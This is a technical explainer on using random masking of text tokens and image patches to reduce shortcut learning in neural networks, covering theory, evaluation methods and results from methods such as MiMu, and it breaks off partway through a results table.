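# Random masking of text tokens and image patches to reduce shortcut learning, and how much to mask

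## Shortcuts, masks and the masked fraction

In random masking, developers hide a randomly chosen part of each training example, such as some of the words in a sentence or some of the squares in a picture, and train a machine-learning model on what is left. They do this to save computation, to keep models from memorising their training data, and to discourage models from learning shortcuts. The effect on shortcuts depends on how much of the input they hide.

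A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a learned decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses it for the feature in the data that such a rule relies on, which is the more convenient definition when deciding what to hide. Models learn shortcuts because training adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a measure of how far their predictions fall from the correct labels. A stray cue that goes with the label lowers the loss just as the real evidence does.

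ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, contains a well-documented shortcut. Many of the training pictures in its "carton" class have a watermark across the centre, in Chinese characters that give the name of a carton factory or of a person to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that ResNet-50, a standard image network, relied on the watermark region to predict "carton". The carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is held out of training to test models, have no watermark, and ResNet-50 got 48% of them right, against 76% over all classes. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, with a goldfish, for example, classified as a carton.

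Text has shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which gives this example, reports that 2,158 pairs in MNLI, a large training set for the task, fit the word-overlap rule and 261 break it. Even the 261 do little to discourage the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model could handle those with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

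Random masking doesn't require knowing what the cue is. If masking hides the watermark in a large share of the training examples, the model can keep its loss low only by learning other evidence as well.

Random masking is older than its use against shortcut learning. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a random share of each input to zero and trained a network to restore the missing values. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout, which switches off a random half of a network's hidden units each time a training example is presented. Also dropping 20% of the input pixels cut the errors on a standard test of handwritten digits from about 130 to about 110. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization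 of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, masked a square region of the image, and Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, masked a rectangle of varying size, both partly to prepare networks for objects partially hidden behind others. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a language model to predict masked words.

### Positions and the masked fraction

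The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch like a token. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patches. The network turns each token or patch into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second embedding for its position in the sequence.

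Most image models of this kind add a class token, an extra position that holds no part of the picture and that the model uses to produce its answer. For sentence pairs, developers join both sentences into one sequence with a separator between them. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method against shortcuts tested on both text and images, uses typical sizes of 197 positions for a picture, including the class token, and at most 128 tokens for a sentence pair.

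The masked fraction, r, is the share of positions hidden in a training example. The share left visible is the retention probability, q = 1 − r. At r = 0.5, a model receives 98 of the 196 image patches or 64 of 128 text tokens.

Two experiments with the same masked fraction r can still differ in how they draw the mask. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides a fixed number of patches in every picture. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (Xu, Bowen and Taheri, 2025) hides each token independently with a fixed probability, so r is only an average. This difference matters for short texts because at r = 0.1, a 20-token sentence loses two tokens on average, but about one time in eight it loses none.

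Two older image methods use block masking, which hides a contiguous region, whereas scattered masking hides single positions all over the input. For the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor chose a 16×16 square, which would hide a quarter of the image if it always lay inside the frame. They centred it on a random pixel and let it extend past the edge, so it hides about 19% on average. Zhong and colleagues left half of their images whole and erased between 2% and 40% of the area of each of the others.

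### How to hide a position

Deletion is the most thorough method. He and colleagues remove the hidden patches from the sequence, and position embeddings mark where the remaining ones belong. Deletion also saves computation, because the network never processes the missing patches. *Masking meets Supervision* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) runs each training picture through the network twice, once whole and once with half of its patches deleted, which takes about 1.5 times the usual computation.

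A developer can instead keep the position and set its embedding to zero, much as Vincent and colleagues did with raw input values. If the position embedding is added afterwards, the network still receives a signal that something was there. A mask token, a single learned embedding that replaces every hidden token or patch, signals this more explicitly. However, it creates a mismatch, because the network receives it throughout training but never in use. Devlin and colleagues reduced this mismatch by putting the mask token in only 80% of the positions they had picked for prediction. They put a random word in another 10% and left the remaining 10% unchanged.

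He and colleagues measured how much the mismatch lowers accuracy on images. When they trained only a simple classifier on top of the pretrained network, accuracy was 73.5% if masked patches had been deleted and 59.6% if mask tokens had been used in the main part of the network. When they went on training the whole network, the gap shrank to 84.9% against 84.2%, so further training on intact images apparently repairs much of the damage.

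For networks that need a complete grid of pixels, developers fill the masked region with other values. DeVries and Taylor centre the pixel values on zero and then fill the region with zeros, which makes it roughly the average colour. Zhong and colleagues compared filling it with random noise, the average colour, black and white. All four worked better than training without erasing, and noise and the average colour worked better than black or white.

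The remaining method blocks attention inside the transformer. In each layer, every position gathers information from the others and weights each one by a number, the attention weight. Blocking attention to a position means setting the weights that point to it to zero. Zhao and colleagues mask attention weights in a similar way. Hiding a position completely requires blocking it in every layer, because its content reaches other positions through any unblocked layer. A complete block gives the class token the same information as deletion but doesn't save computation.

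With any of these methods, developers normally draw a new mask each time an example is used. Over 100 passes through the data at r = 0.5, each patch of a picture is visible about 50 times. The watermark therefore stays in the training data, and masking only makes it an unreliable cue.

When the model is used, nothing is masked, so it gets more of each input than it did in training. DeVries and Taylor found that their method worked well only if the network also saw some nearly whole images during training. They achieved this either by letting the masked square extend past the image's edge or by applying a fully contained square to only half of the images.

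### Three practices called masking

In supervised training with masked inputs, the model reads a partly hidden example and predicts its label. Cutout, Random Erasing and the token masking of Xu and colleagues work this way. This practice bears most directly on shortcuts, because it makes the cue unreliable while the model is learning to connect inputs with labels. Heo and colleagues use a variant with self-distillation, in which the model learns from the true label on the intact picture and learns to match its own output for that picture when it sees the masked copy.

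Masked pretraining needs no labels. The model receives a partly hidden example and predicts the hidden part. BERT predicts words, with 15% of tokens picked for prediction, and the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues predicts pixels, with 75% of patches hidden. Developers then train the network further on labelled examples, usually intact ones. The network can use any shortcut in the labelled data at that stage, so masked pretraining can reduce shortcut learning only indirectly, through the features learned in pretraining.

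Loss masking leaves some positions out of the loss without hiding them from the model. Masked pretraining often includes a form of it. He and colleagues, for example, compute the loss only on the hidden patches, because including the visible ones lowered accuracy by about half a point. On its own, loss masking doesn't protect against shortcuts the way hiding inputs does, since the model can still use a shortcut cue wherever its predictions count toward the loss.

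### Measuring robustness and underfitting

According to Zhao and colleagues, a model keeps using strong shortcuts if too few positions are masked, but uses the real features too little and learns the task poorly if too many are. These two failures need separate measurements.

Researchers measure reliance on a shortcut with a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as the watermarked copy of ImageNet's validation images. For word overlap, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, but in half the pairs the first does not entail the second. The four models they tested did well on ordinary MNLI data. Their accuracy on HANS was nearly perfect when the correct answer was "entailment" but mostly below 10% when it was not, compared with 50% for guessing.

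Average accuracy on a test set like HANS can mislead, because a model that answers "entailment" every time scores exactly 50%. Zhao and colleagues report separate scores for the two halves of PAWS, which tests whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. Their ordinary BERT model scored 85.2% on pairs with the same meaning and 23.2% on pairs with different meanings.

The gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also be misleading, because a network with a smaller gap may still be less accurate on the shifted data. Among the networks that Li and colleagues tested, one trained on pictures with altered textures lost 17.3 points on watermarked pictures, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 26.7. But the texture-trained network started from 60.1%, so it ended at 42.8% on the watermarked pictures, below the standard network's 49.4%.

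When data contain several shortcuts, removing one can make some correct answers wrong. Alavi analyses a simple model in which each cue adds to the score of the right answer when it agrees with the label and subtracts from it when it does not. Suppose the real feature has weight 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. When the watermark misleads and the background helps, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the answer is right. If the model stops relying on the background, the score drops to −1 and the answer is wrong. Many researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of helpful and misleading cues that the model handles worst. In Alavi's analysis, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

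All these tests cover only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a model can pass them without using the features that matter for the task. Some experimenters plant the shortcut themselves, so they know exactly what to look for. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit the internal representations of image models, stamps each training picture with a text watermark for its class, then tests on pairs of class and watermark where the wrong text sharply lowers accuracy.

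Underfitting shows up as a high training loss on intact inputs. The loss on masked inputs is a poor guide because it tends to rise with the masked fraction r as the examples get harder. Heo and colleagues tracked both losses while training a vision transformer on ImageNet with half of the patches hidden. Compared with ordinary training, masking gave a lower loss on masked images, a clearly higher loss on intact ones, and lower validation accuracy. Accuracy alone can't identify underfitting, because low accuracy on new intact inputs can also come from overfitting, where the model has memorised its training examples and the training loss is low.

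A higher intact loss is still ambiguous when the training data contain a shortcut. If the real evidence does not determine every label, the shortcut carries extra information about the training labels, and a model that stops using it must do somewhat worse on them. Alavi calls this the price of robustness on data like the training data. Accuracy on the shifted test set helps to resolve the ambiguity. If accuracy rises along with the intact loss, the model has probably stopped using the shortcut. If accuracy falls while the loss rises, the mask is probably hiding too much of the task.

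## What theory says about masking and the choice between cues

No theory of masking covers a full-size transformer. Researchers can calculate the chance that a random mask hides a cue, and they have solved a few small models exactly. These models show how masking can make a learner switch from one cue to another, including from a useful cue to a shortcut.

### How often a random mask hides a cue

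Random masking at rate r hides a telltale one-token word with probability r. At r = 0.1, the model still sees the word nine times out of ten.

A watermark usually covers more than one patch. Suppose it fills 4 of an image's 196 patches and the mask hides exactly K patches, chosen at random. The chance that all four are among them follows from the hypergeometric formula for drawing without replacement:

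P(all four hidden) = K(K−1)(K−2)(K−3) / (196 · 195 · 194 · 193)

This is slightly less than r⁴. For r = 0.1, K is 20 and the chance is about 1 in 12,000. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 pictures per class, so in 100 passes through the carton class the model would see about 11 pictures with a four-patch watermark fully masked. At r = 0.5, it would see about 7,900.

Masking also removes true evidence. When the answer depends on two cues, such as a word and the object it refers to, both survive with probability about q². The table gives these probabilities for a 196-patch image in which each single cue occupies one patch.

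| Masked fraction r | One-patch cue hidden | Four-patch shortcut wholly hidden | Two cues both visible | Four-patch shortcut hidden, one-patch true cue visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.008% | 81% | 0.007% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.8% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 31% | 6% | 8% |

The last column counts the most useful draws, in which the model has to answer from the true cue alone. For a shortcut of k positions and a true cue of one position, their share is about r^k · (1 − r), which peaks at r = k/(k + 1), or 0.5 for a one-token shortcut and 0.8 for a four-patch one. If the true evidence needs two cues, the peaks drop to 1/3 and 2/3. The peaks aren't enough to choose r, because the count leaves out how much a model learns from each draw and how much the other draws harm it. But they show that the useful range of r rises with the size of the shortcut and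 falls with the size of the true evidence.

The four-patch figures also hold only if one visible patch is enough for the network to recognise the watermark. If it needs all four, a mask at r = 0.1 makes the watermark unrecognisable in 35% of draws. The mask's shape matters too. A 7×7 block placed at random inside the 14×14 grid hides a quarter of the image. It covers a 2×2 watermark at the exact centre 56% of the time, but one in a corner less than 2% of the time. Scattered masking of a quarter of the patches hides either one in about 0.4% of draws. Some shortcuts have no single position that a mask could hide. The word-overlap rule in natural language inference depends on the whole sentence pair, so hiding one word leaves the overlap among the others intact.

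Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, proved that such draws can change what a network learns. Each picture in their model contains one patch with a real feature of its class, one patch with strong random noise, and other patches with weak noise. The noise is unrelated to the class, so it is not a shortcut in the usual sense, but a two-layer network can label the training pictures correctly by memorising it instead of learning the feature. The network learns common features faster than it memorises strong noise, and rare features more slowly. With intact inputs it therefore fits the pictures with rare features by memorising their noise, after which the loss provides almost no gradient for learning those features. The trained network has perfect accuracy on the training set but does no better than chance on new pictures with rare features.

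Hiding random patches can help a network learn rare features because some masks remove the strong noise and leave the feature. In a simulation that hid one of the three patches in each picture, this happened with a third of masks. A network trained on intact pictures learned only the features found in 80% of a class's pictures, while one trained on masked pictures also learned those found in 15%. Neither learned those found in 5%, which a network learns more slowly than it memorises even the weak noise. In the theorem's larger pictures, weak noise fills too many patches for a mask to remove it all. Oh and Yun note that hiding a larger area removes more noise but also more of the features.

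### Masking as a penalty on large weights

For linear regression, the effect of masking has an exact form. The model predicts a label y by adding up its inputs x, each multiplied by a weight w. Suppose a mask sets each input to zero with probability r, independently, and divides the surviving inputs by q to keep their average unchanged. Averaged over masks, the prediction then equals the prediction on the intact input. The average squared error is the squared error of that average prediction plus the variance that the mask adds. One input contributes a variance of w²x²(1/q − 1), and 1/q − 1 equals r/(1 − r). Adding up the inputs gives

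average masked loss = (y − Σ wx)² + r/(1 − r) · Σ w²x²

Training on masked inputs is equivalent to training on intact inputs with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is scaled by r/(1 − r), where r is the masking rate. This factor is 0.11 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 0.5 and 3 at r = 0.75. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for a wider family of models, exactly for linear regression and approximately for the rest. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) derives the same factor for methods that mask a model's weights instead of its inputs.

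Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smallest when a model spreads weight across cues that carry the same information. A weight of 1 on one cue gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each of two identical cues gives a total penalty of 0.5. Training with masking therefore favors using the true cue alongside the shortcut.

Masking also tends to make every weight smaller. If n cues each equal the label, which is +1 or −1, the best weight for each is 1/(n + r/(1 − r)), where r is the masking rate. At r = 0.75, a model with one cue outputs only 0.25 on intact inputs whose label is 1, while a model with five such cues outputs 0.63. Both models underfit, but the effect is smaller when the evidence appears in several places.

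But the penalty does not depend on the labels or on where a cue came from. Suppose the shortcut is copied over four positions and the true cue occupies one. All five predict the label perfectly in training, so the penalty is lowest when they have equal weight, and the shortcut gets 80% of the total. At r = 0.5 each weight is 1/6, and when the shortcut points to the wrong label the output is 1/6 − 4/6 = −0.5. Gradient descent on intact inputs, starting from zero weights, would also spread the weight equally and would give −0.6, so masking moves the output slightly closer to zero but the prediction is still wrong. Random masking spreads weight across the predictive positions, which favors the cue that occupies more of them. If the true cue occupied four positions and the shortcut one, the true cue would get the 80%.

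Masking can even create reliance on a shortcut. For example, if a true cue always equals the label and a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, each in one position, linear regression on intact inputs with enough data puts a weight of 1 on the true cue and 0 on the shortcut, because the shortcut adds nothing. Minimising the masked loss gives weights of 0.79 on the true cue and 0.15 on the shortcut at r = 0.1, 0.40 and 0.24 at r = 0.5, and 0.22 and 0.16 at r = 0.75. The shortcut gains weight because it is useful whenever the mask hides the true cue. Its share of the total weight rises from zero without masking to 16%, 37% and 42% at these three rates.

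Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved how the ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, affects a linear regression's reliance on spurious cues such as an image's background. They measure this reliance by replacing the real content of an input (a boat, say) with unrelated content, keeping the background, and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Without a penalty, the model doesn't rely on the background on average. As the penalty grows, reliance rises and then falls towards zero along with all the weights. Under their conditions, which include having many more examples than inputs, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies where reliance is still rising. Tuning the masked fraction on ordinary test data could likewise select a model that relies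 on spurious cues.

Their result for larger models is less discouraging for masking. A model with far more weights than training examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer sets none. In line with this, the two-layer networks they trained on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks relied on the spurious feature even when the penalty was almost zero. So networks, unlike the linear example, start out relying on the spurious feature to some extent, and masking could reduce that reliance.

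The penalty changes again for logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no label. Wager and colleagues approximate it as ½ · r/(1 − r) · Σ p(1 − p)x²w², summed over examples and inputs. An input adds to this penalty only in examples where it is present and the prediction is uncertain. A rare feature that makes the model confident when it appears can therefore have a large weight and add little to the penalty. One simulation used 75 training examples, with 50 useful features that were each present 4% of the time and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On test examples where a useful feature was present, masked training got 73% right, and training with an ordinary penalty on squared weights got 66%. The gap over all test examples was smaller, at 55% to 53%.

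Wager and colleagues add that this advantage applies only to rare, informative features that appear with others that make the prediction confident. Rare words in document classification often meet this condition, which may explain why masking works well there. A shortcut can meet it too. For example, a watermark found almost only in one class of a thousand is rare and highly predictive, and the penalty would do little to reduce its weight.

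### When a penalty suppresses the true features

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties against shortcuts. They did not test masking, but one of their penalties, L2, is the ridge penalty. Their models use known true features listed by a domain expert, unknown true features, and shortcuts. A network extracts the unknown features and the shortcuts together, so the developer can't tell them apart. L2 therefore penalises both and leaves the known features alone. They compared it with L1, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, with EYE, which combines L1 and L2, and with a version of L2 that gives smaller penalties to features with larger estimated causal effects on the label.

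They claim in one proposition that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight. This is too strong in general, because the weight rises from 0 to 0.24 in the example with the 90% shortcut. Their proof sketch shows that L2 shrinks weights along combinations of correlated features, but a single feature's weight can still grow while its combination shrinks. The same shrinkage also affects the unknown true features, which they call over-regularisation.

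The simulations had two known features, two unknown ones and one shortcut. When the shortcut correlated only with the known features, every penalty stopped the model from relying on it, since the model could get the same information from features that carried no penalty. When the shortcut also correlated with the unknown features, L1 moved the weight onto the shortcut, L2 spread it over the shortcut and the true features, and L1, L2 and EYE all increased dependence on the shortcut. Only the penalty based on causal effects worked, and it was given accurate estimates of those effects. Random masking has no list of known features to exempt, so it is closer to the cases that failed.

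In Hong and colleagues' experiments on real data, weak penalties left the shortcut in place and very strong ones removed the ability to predict. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in training and the match was reversed in testing. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive example above a negative one, by almost 0.9. On MultiNLI, they made negation words a shortcut for "contradiction". Penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on those words but also made predictions worse. In hospital data, they built shortcuts that closely tracked the length of a patient's stay in intensive care, and the penalties did little.

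The best strength also depends on factors unrelated to shortcuts. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) analyses dropout of hidden units in a small network and reports that the best constant probability of keeping a unit falls as the labels get noisier. Two datasets with the same shortcut but different amounts of label noise could therefore need different masked fractions.

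### A shortcut that the model learns faster

The penalty describes where training ends if it runs to its optimum, but not how quickly a model learns each cue. Models often prefer a shortcut because they learn it sooner. *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes learning speed in a theoretical model with two cues. Its method trains robot controllers, which receive camera images and a written instruction, on partly masked inputs first and intact inputs afterwards. This raised success rates in the paper's robot trials.

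In the model, a visual cue and a language cue each equal +1 or −1, and they always agree in training. The language cue defines the right answer and the visual cue is the shortcut. The output is s times the visual cue plus w times the language cue, and both weights start at zero. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The visual weight responds g times as strongly to the same error:

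- rate of change of s = g(1 − s − w)
- rate of change of w = 1 − s − w

Both weights stop moving when s + w = 1, and by then s has grown g times as much as w, so the final weights are s = g/(g + 1) and w = 1/(g + 1). With g = 4 they are 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.2 for the true cue. The training loss is zero, so the problem cannot be detected from the training data. If the visual cue is then flipped to contradict the instruction, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 instead of 1, and the loss, half the squared error, is 1.28.

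Now suppose a mask hides each cue independently and leaves it visible with probability q, without rescaling. A weight changes only when its cue is visible, and the other cue is then visible with probability q:

- rate of change of s = gq(1 − s − qw)
- rate of change of w = q(1 − w − qs)

These rates are zero when both weights equal 1/(1 + q). The speed advantage g affects the path the weights take but not their final values. At q = 0.7, both weights reach 0.59.

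This model gives the wrong output on intact inputs. Masking often left only one cue visible during training, so each weight grew large enough to supply more than half of the answer. When both cues are visible, their contributions add up to 2/(1 + q), which is 1.18 at q = 0.7 instead of 1. Further training on intact inputs removes the excess of 0.18, mostly from the shortcut, whose weight falls four times as fast as the true cue's, just as it rose four times as fast before. The weights end at 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.55 for the true cue. With the shortcut flipped, the output is 0.11, barely on the right side of zero, and the loss is 0.40. Stopping after the masked stage would have given an output of 0 and a loss of 0.50.

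The table below gives the solutions to Lin and colleagues' equations with g = 4. In every column but the last, both stages run until the weights settle. The last column shows how long the masked stage must run for the model to end up relying more on the true cue than on the shortcut. In the same time units, intact training takes 0.9 to remove 99% of its error.

| Masked fraction r | Each weight after masked stage | Output on intact input | Final weights, shortcut / true cue | Loss with shortcut flipped | Masked stage needed |
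|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.28 | n/a |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.47 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.40 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.32 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.20 | 5.4 |

Even a light mask eventually cancels most of the shortcut's lead over the other cue, but it takes far longer than a heavier mask because it rarely hides one cue and leaves the other visible. Lin and colleagues prove that if the model learns the shortcut faster than the other cue, a masked stage of any length leaves it relying less on the shortcut than training on intact inputs throughout. Whatever fraction is masked, the shortcut's final weight stays above zero.

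The benefit of finishing on intact inputs depends on whether the mask rescales visible inputs by 1/q. If it does, as in the derivation of the penalty, the same equations give an output of 0.82 on intact inputs after the masked stage at q = 0.7. Further training then has to add 0.18, and four-fifths of it goes to the shortcut. The weights end at 0.55 for the shortcut and 0.45 for the true cue, the reverse of the result without rescaling, though still better than 0.8 and 0.2. Lin and colleagues did not rescale in their robot experiments. It is uncertain whether a real transformer trained without rescaling overshoots as the equations predict, because its attention layers normalise their weights and do not simply add up cues.

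This model and the example with the 90% shortcut lead to opposite conclusions about masking because their shortcuts differ. A shortcut that is always right in training is indistinguishable from the true cue in the data. How much the model relies on each cue then depends on how fast it learns them, and masking removes most of that effect. If the shortcut is sometimes wrong and training on intact inputs runs long enough to exploit that, the model can come to rely on the true cue without masking, and masking makes the difference in reliability between the cues less clear. In both cases, a redundant cue has a separate advantage that masking does not remove.

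### Evidence that needs two cues at once

Lin and colleagues' model has a second output, which shows the danger of hiding too much. In their example, a robot has to fetch whichever cup matches the plate's colour. The instruction alone doesn't identify the cup, and neither does the picture alone. The model represents this with a scene cue C and an instruction cue H, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is their product C·H. Its output is

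√λ · (b + u + c) + max(u, 0) · C·H

and the second term is present only when both cues are visible. The trainable number u is a gate that lets the combined evidence through, and it starts at 1. At zero or below, the gate is shut. The same u also belongs to an unwanted offset, b + u + c, where b is trainable and starts at 0 and c is a fixed number above 1. The fixed number λ sets how much the offset adds to the loss.

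Training can remove the offset by lowering b, u, or both. Whenever a mask hides C or H, the model gets no signal that the gate is useful, and removing the offset lowers u. When both cues are visible, with probability q², their combined evidence raises u back towards 1. If u reaches zero, this upward effect disappears and the gate can stay shut permanently.

The guarantee comes from comparing two losses. Leaving out a constant, the average loss at the start is λ(1 + c)²/2, all of it due to the offset. With the gate shut, the loss is at least q²/2, whatever the value of b. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so a model that starts below q²/2 can never reach a shut gate. The pathway therefore survives if

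λ(1 + c)² < q²

Lin and colleagues give the example of c = 2, λ = 1/64 and q = 0.5. The left side is then 9/64, or about 0.14, and the right side is 0.25, so the gate stays open. With the same c and λ, the guarantee holds for any q above 0.375, or a masked fraction below 0.625.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At q = 0.25 it fails, since 0.14 is more than 0.06, yet solving the equations shows that u falls to about 0.59 and then climbs back to 1. In this example, the gate shuts and the pathway is lost only when q is below about 0.09.

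Training on images alone, or on instructions alone, shuts the gate because the two cues never appear together. In the example this takes about 35 units of training time, and intact inputs can't reopen the gate afterwards. The gate also stays open if training uses intact inputs from the start, so masking isn't needed to preserve the pathway. In this model, masking reduces reliance on the shortcut without the damage that hiding a whole input type causes.

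This theory does not tell us what fraction to mask in practice. λ and c describe an invented model, and nobody can yet measure them in a real network. The q in the condition is also the chance that a cue survives masking, which can differ greatly from the chance that a token does. For example, an object spread over 30 patches stays recognisable under masks that would usually hide a single decisive word. In SCAP, the mask is applied after the image encoder, so visible patches may already contain information from hidden ones. Lin and colleagues state that their analysis does not predict the best token fraction, and they chose theirs by experiment.

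## Experiments in which the shortcut is known

In a model with two weights, you can see directly how much it relies on each cue. With a full-size network, experimenters get closest to this by planting a shortcut or by testing on data designed so that a known shortcut fails. Zhao and colleagues tested their method, MiMu, this way on both text and images, and they report that masking worked best at 20% of tokens and 10% of patches. But MiMu changes several things in training besides masking, and those changes may account for much of the result.

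### How MiMu works

Zhao and colleagues first trained a network on each of five versions of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes: objects alone, objects with their backgrounds, objects with added watermarks, objects with both, and objects with backgrounds and two watermarks. They then tested on pictures with random backgrounds, misleading watermarks or both. The network trained on objects alone did best overall. Training with backgrounds gave the worst results, and training with both backgrounds and watermarks gave worse results than training with watermarks only. They call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one, and warn that a remedy might remove the weak shortcut but leave the strong one.

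MiMu trains two copies of the same network, one after the other. The source model comes first. It learns from the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss plus the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct ones. This extra term costs most when the model is confident and wrong, and Zhao and colleagues add it because networks that rely on shortcuts tend to be overconfident. They call this step calibration. They then fix the source model's weights and train the target model on the sum of three losses:

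total loss = label loss + λ₁ · distillation loss + λ₂ · attention loss

The label loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The distillation loss pushes the target model's output probabilities towards those of the source model. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

Zhao and colleagues use random masking in the attention loss. For each position, they compute the average attention it receives, using the last layer of the source model and all layers of the target model. They mask N positions at random and compare the two models on the remaining l − N, where l is the sequence length. After rescaling both sets of attention weights to run from 0 to 1, they average the differences over the half of the positions where the models differ most. They compare the unmasked positions because a strong shortcut may be among them, and because the calibrated source model attends to a wider range of positions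 than an ordinary one. Finally, they recalibrate the target model by fitting a small logistic regression to the scores of each class. The model predicts the class with the highest recalibrated probability.

It is unclear whether the mask blocks the target model's attention or only changes its loss. Zhao and colleagues describe "randomly masking partial attention positions" to spread the target model's focus, which suggests that the model gets nothing from those positions. But the only formula in the paper that involves the mask is the attention loss, where it leaves N positions out of the comparison. If that is all the mask does, the target model sees every token and patch throughout, and the procedure is a form of loss masking, which doesn't stop a model from using a cue.

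### Results on word overlap

For text, Zhao and colleagues trained BERT on two large sets of sentence pairs in which the shortcut is word overlap. One was MNLI, with HANS as the shifted test set. The other was Quora Question Pairs, with 363,846 training pairs of questions labelled as duplicate or not, and with PAWS as the shifted test set. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is the unweighted average of the two PAWS columns, so 50 there is no better than guessing.

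| Training | MNLI, matched | HANS | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | PAWS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 | 54.2 |
| Calibrated source model only | 83.9 | 65.5 | 82.1 | 21.0 | 51.6 |
| Masking stage, uncalibrated source | 84.1 | 68.8 | 59.3 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Full MiMu | 83.2 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 54.6 | 62.2 |

On HANS, calibration raised accuracy by 4.0 points and the masking stage added another 5.2. Zhao and colleagues give only one overall figure for HANS, which could hide a drop in accuracy on pairs whose right answer is "entailment". There is reason to suspect such a drop, because on PAWS the masking stage raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 21.0% to 54.6% but lowered it on duplicates from 82.1% to 69.8%. Part of that change comes from the model answering "not duplicate" more often.

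The average over the two halves of PAWS was still 8 points higher than with ordinary training, so the full method does distinguish the pairs better. With an uncalibrated source model, the same masking stage reduced errors on one half but added errors on the other, leaving the average slightly below that of ordinary training.

Sample reweighting, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance, did better than MiMu on PAWS as a whole. It starts from a list of hand-made word-overlap features and gives less weight to training pairs that those features alone can label. It averaged 69.9%, with 89.2% on duplicates and 50.6% on non-duplicates. MiMu did better on non-duplicates and slightly better on HANS (70.7% against 69.2%). It also kept its accuracy on MNLI's mismatched validation pairs, which come from kinds of text missing from the training set, scoring 83.8% against 81.2% for sample reweighting.

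### Results on watermarks and backgrounds

For images, Zhao and colleagues added watermarks to the ImageNet-9 training data, giving each class its own word, such as "Copyright" or "License", in varying sizes, colours and positions. They trained a large vision transformer, already pretrained on a bigger set of images, and tested it on three altered versions of 4,185 pictures. Accuracies are again in percent.

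| Training | Ordinary pictures | Random background | Misleading watermark | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Calibrated source model only | 97.5 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| Masking stage, uncalibrated source | 97.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| Full MiMu | 97.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

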